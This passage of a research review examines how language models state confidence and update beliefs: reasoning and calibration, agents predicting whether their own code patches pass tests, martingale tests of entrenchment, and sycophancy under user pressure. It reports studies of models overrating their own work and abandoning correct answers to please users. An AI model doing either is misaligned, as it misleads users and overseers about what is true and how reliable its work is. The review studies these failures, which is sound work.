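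The rows for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking switched on, are identical to three decimal places in the main results, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Leaving out either model would still give 27 wins out of 30. But a mistake could undermine what would otherwise be the cleanest comparison, because Qwen3 was the only model that Yoon and colleagues tested with thinking both on and off.

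The researchers also interrupted models partway through a chain of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while the ordinary models generally did not improve and sometimes got worse. In one example, a model answered "Cleisthenes" to a question about ancient Athens at every interruption. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact about him, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected that alternative.

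To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered for calibration, Yoon and colleagues had another model edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for its confidence again. Removing detours and reconsidered ideas raised calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as the 0.150 with no chain of thought. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the error to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. Without these hedges, the model was too confident overall but still gave lower confidence to its wrong answers.

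But when the researchers made models think longer by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought, calibration didn't consistently improve. The benefit seems to come from considering alternatives rather than from writing more.

These findings are compatible with the damage from RLVR because the experiments make different comparisons. Ma, Wen and colleagues and *CALIBER* compare the same model before and after training. Yoon and colleagues mostly compare finished models that differ in several ways. One of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen, learnt to reason by imitating a larger model's chains of thought, and the ordinary models had already been tuned too. RLVR may raise a model's stated confidence, while a long chain of thought may give it more chances to detect that it might be wrong.

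### Studies that seem to disagree

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, also found that reasoning helps, but they used problems where the model has to list every solution, such as all the valid timetables for a set of courses. They compared the confidence the model stated afterwards with the share of solutions it had found. With short reasoning, the calibration error for timetables was above 78 points for every family of models. Long reasoning lowered it to single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini, but it stayed above 56 points for the open models.

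Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled found only about 10% of the valid timetables, and its confidence was off by 77 points. Combining the solutions from 32 separate runs raised the share found to about 50% and cut the error to 64 points. Further rounds of reflection tended to lower the models' confidence, which makes sense for this task because finding a missed solution is a reason to suspect that there are more.

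Two of the three comparisons in this study used different models (DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini against o4-mini). Only the Qwen3-8B comparison shows what happens when the same model thinks for longer.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They showed models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the models to guess the hidden labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% on average without thinking, and by 21.3% when it could use up to 384 tokens to think. It guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without thinking, 45.0% with a small thinking budget, about 35.7% with 768 tokens, and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576.

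In the study by Lacombe and colleagues, the model was guessing how sure other people were, so it could be 90% confident that a statement deserved the label "low confidence". Their result is evidence that brief thinking can make a model overstate how settled a scientific claim is, which matters to anyone using it to learn about climate change. They call this a decline in calibration, but it isn't evidence that the model becomes overconfident in its own answers.

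They also found that giving the model a search engine raised its accuracy to 88.3%, and concluded that finding evidence helps more than thinking. But the reports print each label in brackets directly after the statement, so a search could have returned the answer itself.

Longer reasoning seems to reduce overconfidence in the results of Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), although their paper, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, claims that it can make a model overconfident. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, with instructions that ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches. Its accuracy rose from 46.1% with direct answers to 73.9% with the most reasoning, and the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy fell from 49 points to 24.5.

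The claim is based on expected calibration error (ECE), which rose from 0.044 with no reasoning to 0.104 with a little, then fell to 0.015 with the most. But with the most reasoning, the model was 98.4% confident on average and 73.9% accurate. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so if these figures describe the same responses, it must have been at least 0.245. Only 42% of responses across the whole experiment were usable, which adds to the uncertainty.

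| Study | What the confidence is about | Comparison | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is right | R1-Distill-Qwen and an ordinary model | ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042 instead of 0.129 |
| Guan and colleagues | Whether the list of solutions is complete | Long and short reasoning, three families of models | Calibration error fell, but stayed above 56 points for open models |
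| Lacombe and colleagues | How sure scientists are of a claim | Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0 and 384 thinking tokens | Overestimate rose from 6% to 21.3% |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Whether the model's own answer is right | Llama-3.1-8B with four sets of instructions | Gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 to 24.5 points |

Most of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. When models judge their own answers, reasoning is mostly associated with better calibration. There are exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which became more overconfident after working through the logic problems. A model can also become better calibrated overall while growing more confident in its wrong answers.

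### Confidence before thinking and confidence after it

With x for the question, z for the chain of thought and ŷ for the answer, *CALIBER* writes the chance of solving a problem and the chance that a particular answer is right as

before = P(correct | x)

after = P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

Suppose a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts. Its confidence before each attempt should be 60%. After an attempt, its confidence should be higher if the reasoning went well and lower if it went badly. A perfect judge would end up at 100% on the six successes and 0% on the four failures, while a judge that learnt nothing from the attempts would stay at 60% on all ten.

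In both cases, the average after thinking is still 60%. If a model's confidence over a large set of attempts averages 60% before thinking and 80% after, at least one of those figures must be miscalibrated. Better accuracy from thinking doesn't justify the rise, because the first estimate should already have allowed for the thinking to come.

A model's confidence in an answer it gives without thinking is weak evidence about whether it can predict its own success, because it may reach a different answer after thinking.

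*CALIBER* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate its confidence before and after thinking. On tests unlike its training problems, the model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after thinking when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small, so a user who saw a model's confidence go from 70% to 73% would learn little about whether the answer was correct.

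### Agents judging their own work

Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before, during and after much longer pieces of work. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to solve each task by writing a patch (a set of changes to the existing code). The benchmark's tests determined whether the patch worked.

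A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but couldn't change it or see the test results. Before the work began, it saw only the problem description and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In a final version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

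The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with AUROC in brackets. The column headings give the share of tasks each model solved.

| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
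| After 50% of the steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After seeing the finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After looking for bugs in the patch | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

A well-calibrated judge of Claude's work would average 27% in every row, whatever information it had at that stage. Claude's estimates fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61%. The agents seem to have become less confident while watching unfinished work, and more confident again when they saw a complete patch.

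Claude's doubts during the work were a poor guide to which attempts would fail. Its average confidence in successful attempts stayed within five points of its average confidence in failed ones throughout. Its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on the others (38 points). Stopping attempts whenever confidence fell sharply would therefore have ended some successful ones.

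Seeing a finished patch can also make an agent overconfident. Before work began on a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the first agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the patch, the estimating agent raised its estimate to 82% because the logic looked sound, but the patch failed.

### How much the agent results prove

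The overconfidence is too large to be sampling error. With 100 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about four or five percentage points, while the gaps between estimated and actual success after the work were 38 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Across all models and methods, agents gave at least a 70% chance of success to 62% of the attempts that failed, and less than a 30% chance to only 11% of those that succeeded.

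GPT solved 35% of the tasks, so giving every patch a 35% chance of being correct would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. The agent that inspected the patches scored 0.40. Looking for bugs improved this to 0.31, still worse than giving every patch the same 35% chance.

It is much less certain whether the agents judge better before or after the work. AUROC was higher before the work for all three models, even though the agents had less information then, but the differences were only 0.02 to 0.09. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. There were only 22 to 35 successes per model, so the agents could have been little better than chance at both stages.

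The gap might also arise because agents favour code written by their own model. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini estimate the chance that their own and each other's patches were correct on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause.

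Faulty tests are harder to dismiss. If a test wrongly rejects a working patch, an agent that correctly judged the patch to work is counted as overconfident. Suppose faulty tests had rejected working patches on 30 of the 100 tasks for each model. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. Gemini would still be overconfident by 25 points, but GPT's gap would shrink to eight points and Claude's to four. This assumption is extreme, since the patch may not have worked even on a task with a faulty test, but it shows that the size of the measured gap depends on the quality of the tests.

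### Telling the agent to look for bugs

An instruction to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches that received at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

One patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and saw that a later function would drop the identifier from the result. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

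But lower estimates can improve an agent's calibration without reflecting better judgement. When most patches fail, subtracting ten points from every estimate can be enough. GPT seems to have done something like this. Its estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on those that failed, and its AUROC didn't improve. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower calibration error, 0.01, by applying Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates. This method uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more accurate probability, without further review of the code.

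The instruction may have helped the other two models find real faults. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed patches and by 8 on working ones, while Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Neither difference was statistically significant in a sample of this size (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini), so a larger experiment would be needed to confirm the effect.

The reviews also cast doubt on whether users can rely on agreement among several models. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure, split at 50%) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When instructed to look for bugs, the three agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. Three overconfident models will usually agree that the work is fine, so their agreement adds little evidence.

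*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also asked models to predict their success on coding tasks before attempting them, and tracked how the predictions changed during the work. It found that every model was overconfident, as Kaddour and colleagues report.

Developers have since released stronger models than the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. If a newer model solved 70% of these tasks and its reviewer still predicted 73%, the average gap would shrink to three percentage points, even if the reviewer had become no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

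## How can one test whether a reasoner updates as it should?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore most of her evidence. Suppose she wants to know which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, and each day she gets a signal that is right 75% of the time. She remembers only the latest signal, so she always gives 75% to the hypothesis it favours. Over many such problems, her 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time. But after ten signals that all favour the same hypothesis, she should be almost certain, and she still reports 75%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use a forecaster like this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to show that calibration can't test updating, because it compares each belief with the final outcome and doesn't measure how one belief leads to the next.

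One way to test updating is to ask the reasoner for every term in Bayes' rule. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, showed seven models some of a patient's measurements and asked each for the probability of diabetes. They also asked how probable the remaining measurements would be with and without diabetes, and calculated the posterior that these answers implied. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes again. The implied and stated posteriors typically differed by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (mean squared differences of 0.06 and about 0.25). For every model except GPT-4o, the stated probability predicted the diagnosis less well after the model saw the extra measurements.

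In this experiment, the models that followed Bayes' rule more closely were also better calibrated. The rank correlation was 0.96, so the two rankings of the seven models differed only by a swap of two adjacent models. Calibration would have been a good guide to updating on this dataset, but seven models and one dataset can't establish a general rule. The forgetful forecaster is a counterexample to any strict rule. The gaps don't prove bad updating, because a model may have stated poor likelihoods and used better ones when it updated. A test that needs no likelihoods would avoid this problem.

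### The martingale property

In the earlier cholesterol test example, Doctor A was 60% sure of disease 1 and gave a high reading a 56% chance. A high reading would raise her credence to 87%, and a low one would cut it to 25%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each reading, is the 60% she started with.

This works for any hypothesis H and any evidence E, because the laws of probability require that

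P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is. So the expected posterior equals the prior. This is called the martingale property, after martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value is always their present value.

The doctor can predict that her credence will probably rise, since she thinks a high reading is more likely than a low one. But she can't expect it to rise on average, because a low reading would lower it by more than a high reading would raise it. If she did expect a higher credence on average, she should have raised it already.

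### Two tests

He and colleagues turned this property into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They record a reasoner's belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

Here b is the starting belief, Δb is the change and β₀ is a constant. The slope M is the Martingale Score, which equals Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b). A rational reasoner's score should be close to zero. A positive score indicates entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. A negative score indicates over-reaction, because beliefs tend to move back towards the middle. If M is 0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 80% will be, on average, five points higher than the change in one that starts at 30%.

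Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a belief moves with how much certainty the reasoner gains. They define movement as the sum of squared changes, and uncertainty as b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at certainty:

movement = Σ (b_{t+1} − b_t)²

uncertainty reduction = b_start(1 − b_start) − b_end(1 − b_end)

For a rational reasoner, the movement in a credence (the sum of its squared changes) equals, on average, the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in turn and tracks her credence that both will land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, her credence drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her credence rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875. Her uncertainty also falls by 0.1875, from 0.25 × 0.75 at the start to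 zero at the end.

The equality follows from the martingale property, which says that the next belief, b′, equals the current belief, b, on average. For one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2b − 1)(b − b′), which therefore averages zero. Excess movement indicates over-reaction, and a shortfall indicates entrenchment. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. In large betting markets on sports events, they found that the two were nearly equal after removing rapid price changes that looked like noise.

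This test can sometimes detect faulty updating from a single question. If a belief starts at 50% and the reasoner eventually learns the answer, correct updating produces an average movement of 0.25, so movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof. A single belief that moves very little doesn't prove an error, because the evidence may have arrived in many small pieces.

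### What the signs can't distinguish

Over-reaction and entrenchment each cover more than one fault. The next table adapts an example from Augenblick and Rabin, in which a reasoner is justifiably 80% sure of a claim and receives a signal that is correct 80% of the time. The biased reasoners raise either the prior odds or the likelihood ratio to a power before multiplying the two. To calculate M, I assume that half of the beliefs start at 80% and half at 20%.

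| How the reasoner updates | After a supporting signal | After an opposing signal | Average | M | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 94% | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Squares the likelihood ratio | 98% | 20% | 73% | −0.22 | +0.040 |
| Takes the square root of the prior odds | 89% | 33% | 71% | −0.30 | +0.053 |
| Squares the prior odds | 98% | 80% | 93% | +0.42 | −0.075 |
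| Takes the square root of the likelihood ratio | 89% | 67% | 82% | +0.06 | −0.011 |
| Ignores the signal | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

A negative score can come from giving too much weight to the evidence or too little to the prior. Psychologists call the second error base-rate neglect. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, point out that it can make a reasoner overreact to new information and yet hold beliefs that are too moderate on average. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reasoner is overconfident.

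The last row shows a fully ossified prior, which passes both tests because a belief that never moves can't move predictably. A reasoner that responds only weakly to evidence gets a small positive score, which shrinks towards zero as its response weakens. A score near zero therefore doesn't rule out ossification, and these tests detect drifting beliefs better than stuck ones. They also miss other errors. If every belief rises by five points, the constant β₀ absorbs the drift and M is zero. The movement test misses any error in updating from exactly 50%, because 2b − 1 is zero there.

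### Entrenchment in chains of thought

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions about real events from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They also considered opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their own views. In a third task, they used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept it.

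Each model reasoned with no special instructions, with an instruction to question its own opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing view. It either wrote a chain of thought or debated a copy of itself. This gave 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction for each way of reasoning. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability for the answer after each step.

Scores were positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. The table gives each subject's average score and the number of settings, out of 18, in which the score was positive and statistically significant.

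| Subject | Chain of thought: average M | Significant | Debate: average M | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 15 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Value-laden questions | 0.10 | 18 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 | 0.14 | 11 |

He and colleagues report mean chain-of-thought scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for value-laden questions and 0.086 for paper review. The paper-review mean matches their individual results only if the three negative scores are treated as positive or excluded. The ordinary mean of those results is 0.057.

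These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If a score of 0.1 held at every step, two beliefs that started 30 points apart would be 48 points apart after five steps. At 0.04, they would be about 37 points apart.

Instructions had the expected effect only in forecasting, where the average score was 0.018 when models had to question their opinions, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.062 when they had to defend their opinions. All three negative scores, two of them statistically significant, came from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment. The score didn't track entrenchment in those settings, perhaps because the instruction pushed most verdicts in the same direction, which would leave more room for beliefs at one end of the scale to move.

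In debate, only 15 of the 54 scores were significant. He et al. conclude from a pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting scores support this, but in paper review the average score was higher in debate than in chains of thought. A turn in a debate may also be a bigger step than a paragraph of reasoning, which would make the two hard to compare.

Forecasts were less accurate in settings where the score was further from zero in either direction. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Settings with a score of zero had a Brier score slightly below that, and settings with a score of 0.04 had one slightly above. The correlation held after adjusting for differences between models and instructions, but it doesn't establish causation. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show this correlation for paper review.

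Another weakness is how beliefs were measured. GPT-4o was prompted to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how far a one-sided argument persuaded GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. This agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings reflect a quirk of GPT-4o, but the same argument could have persuaded all the raters.

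### How noise imitates over-reaction

Any error in measuring beliefs also biases the score. If a judge happens to read a belief as five points too high, its next reading will probably be lower, even if the reasoner hasn't changed its mind. High readings therefore tend to fall and low ones to rise, which looks like over-reaction. If a rational reasoner's true beliefs have variance V, and each reading has an independent error with variance σ², the expected slope in a large sample is

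M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and errors have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. The errors also add 2σ², or 0.005, to the expected movement at each step.

This bias lowers scores, so it can't explain He and colleagues' positive ones. With the noise in this example, a measured score of 0.04 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.1. But their judge rated all the steps of a chain of thought together, so its errors may not have been independent. If it rated every step five points too high, for example, the error would cancel out when calculating the changes between steps.

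Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct the slope by using the reading from one step earlier:

M = Cov(b_{t+1} − b_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1})

The error in that earlier reading does not affect the later change, so independent errors no longer bias the result. In a test on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noise added to its beliefs, the slope was −0.035 without the correction and 0.002 with it.

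In the movement test, an error that inflates one move tends to make the next move go the other way. The test estimates the noise from these reversals and subtracts it. But a reasoner that over-reacts and then corrects itself also produces reversals, so the method may remove some genuine over-reaction along with the noise.

### Over-reaction to experimental results

Akke and colleagues applied these corrected tests to models choosing chemical and biological experiments. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions, peptides, solar cell materials and metal catalysts. In one dataset, a model searched for the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. It chose five combinations per round for ten rounds, and the researchers looked up each result in existing data.

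The researchers varied how much the models could draw on what they already knew. One prompt gave the real names and properties of the chemicals, while another kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". A third removed the chemistry altogether, so the models chose among options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". Each model ran 15 times with each prompt on each dataset.

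The researchers measured the model's beliefs in two ways. They had GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimate the probability the model assigned to each option being in the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the options the model chose. The two measures correlated at 0.76 and gave the same overall result. This part of the study covers 1,350 runs on six datasets. It leaves out the catalyst dataset because beliefs about single ingredients were too hard to define there.

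The models over-reacted at every step with all three prompts. Belief movement exceeded uncertainty reduction, and the corrected slope was negative. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overwrote most of their initial beliefs as soon as they saw data. That would fit base-rate neglect at least as well as an exaggerated view of the evidence.

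### When the first credence is wrong

A reasoner can fail both tests even if every update follows Bayes' rule. The martingale property is that a reasoner's *own* expected change in credence is zero. An experimenter measures the average change across real questions, and the two match only if the reasoner's starting credences are calibrated.

Suppose an underconfident reasoner gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. It then receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule moves a 60% belief to 86% after a supporting signal and to 27% after an opposing one. The reasoner expects a supporting signal 56% of the time, which would keep its average belief at 60%. But the claims are true more often than it thinks, so it gets a supporting signal 68% of the time and its average belief rises to 67%. Beliefs that start at 40% fall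 by the same amount on average, so M is about 0.70. An M this high looks like extreme entrenchment, even though the reasoner is only correcting its initial underconfidence.

An overconfident reasoner drifts the other way. If it gives 90% to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 10% to claims that are true 20% of the time, correct updates lower its average on the first group from 90% to about 88%. M is then about −0.04, so the reasoner would look like one that over-reacts.

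This objection threatens Akke and colleagues' result more than He and colleagues', because language models are usually overconfident. Akke and colleagues found a calibration error of about 0.29 in the beliefs they measured, and couldn't tell whether the models or the judge had overstated them. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the beliefs were about which option belonged to the best combination, but the researchers scored them by whether the option's average result was in the top third.

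The same explanation would fit He and colleagues' positive scores only if the models' first credences were too close to 50%. That is possible, since the judge gave its first probability before reading any of the reasoning. But if drift only corrected those credences, we might expect more drift to go with better forecasts, and He and colleagues found that it went with worse ones. A researcher who knows the outcomes can distinguish poor starting credences from poor updating by first checking how often claims at each starting credence prove true. If 80% of the claims that start at 60% are true, some upward drift is warranted.

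### Can both results be right?

Correcting for noise doesn't remove the conflict, since it would make He and colleagues' scores more positive. The clearest difference between the studies is that Akke and colleagues' models received new results every round, while He and colleagues' models received no new information between the first and last steps of their chain of thought. He and colleagues leave responses to outside evidence for future work.

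Both findings may arise because language models give too much weight to the text already in front of them. In a chain of thought, that text is the model's own argument, which often favours its first opinion, so the opinion grows stronger. In a series of experiments, the text is a list of recent results, so the model follows those instead. Akke and colleagues found that the models' choices also stayed unusually close to the experiments already listed in the prompt. When the researchers removed the list and let models use the results only through a statistical tool, the models explored more widely. The researchers didn't report whether this also changed how the models updated their beliefs, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

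The strength of the evidence may matter too. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Five results out of 1,728 possible combinations are weak evidence about which combination is best, so models with the same tendency would overreact to them. Akke and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models overreacted to weak signals, though it used abstract card draws with no scientific content.

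The studies also used different models, judges and subjects, and a round of experiments is a much bigger step than a paragraph of reasoning. A better comparison would give one model the same questions twice, once with time to think and once with new evidence of known strength. Such evidence would also reveal a belief that doesn't move at all, which neither the Martingale Score nor the movement test can detect.

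## What do language models do when evidence contradicts them?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave evidence of known strength to Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. A second prompt then reported another language model's answer and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. This adviser was invented, so the researchers could make it agree with Gemma's first answer, contradict it or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

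The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer. The figure for hidden answers without advice is an estimate from the others.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All cases | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer, yet it gave opposing advice too much weight. A Bayesian who trusts the adviser's stated accuracy should switch only if her own confidence is lower than that accuracy. If she is 80% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, her odds of being right fall from 4:1 to 12:7, or 63%, so she should keep her answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched when a 70% accurate adviser disagreed unless its confidence was above 96%. For a 60% accurate adviser, the threshold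 was 92% instead of 60%. Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, and supporting advice 1.1 times as much. According to the prompt, the adviser had also learnt from the same data as Gemma, which is a reason to discount the advice further, because the two might make the same mistakes.

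### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Seeing its first answer made Gemma more confident, although the answer contained no new information. With no advice, its final confidence was 21 points above the Bayesian figure when the answer was visible and almost equal to it when the answer was hidden. With opposing advice, its final confidence was 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that the opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

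The two errors have opposite effects, so a model can look stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another. Which error is larger depends on how confident the model was beforehand, how strong the advice sounds and whether the model can see what it said before.

Further tests ruled out two simple explanations. One was that Gemma merely copied its earlier answer. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, so its output still depended on the question. The other was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. The effect was about as large when the cities were fictitious and their latitudes came only from the prompt.

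The effect disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from a different model. In that case, Gemma changed 33.2% of answers when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This counts against the idea that models give too much weight to any text in their context, since the same text had an effect only when it appeared to be Gemma's own. *Who Flips?* (2026) found a related effect in seven frontier models, which abandoned correct answers more often when the prompt attributed the counter-argument to the model itself.

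Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their answers when they could see them. These models are now old, and questions about latitude require little reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of sound judgement. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy could help explain why Gemma overweighted opposing advice. But they would expect a sycophantic model to overweight supporting advice too, and Gemma hardly did.

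*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that the user's approval matters less than people assume. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that the models normally got right, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, although a model trying only to please the user should have stopped agreeing.

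On this account, factual sycophancy means overreacting to an unsupported assertion. A model can then appear less sycophantic because it updates less on everything. In a further test, half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the claim supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's claim 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 if we consider only the user's claims, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the trustworthy sources' claims, even though half of all those sources' claims were correct.

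Opus 5 might have been surer of its first answers, which would justify some of this resistance. But that can't explain why a single model, when Shapira and colleagues instructed it not to defer to users, also deferred less to reliable sources. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

Models also differ in which kind of pressure changes their answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models using about 760,000 replayed conversations. In the main experiment, a model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong, and the user then objected. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than in an identical conversation without the objection, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned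 the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opposite opinion and 22 after the mild question. Across ten of the models, how a model ranked under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how it ranked under the other.

The models moved about 40 points more on stories where their repeated answers were already divided than on stories where they were unanimous. This may be reasonable, because the same evidence should change a verdict more easily when a reasoner starts near 50%. Sonnet 5's shift of 17.5 points is harder to justify, because it occurred on stories where the model had given the same verdict all 21 times.

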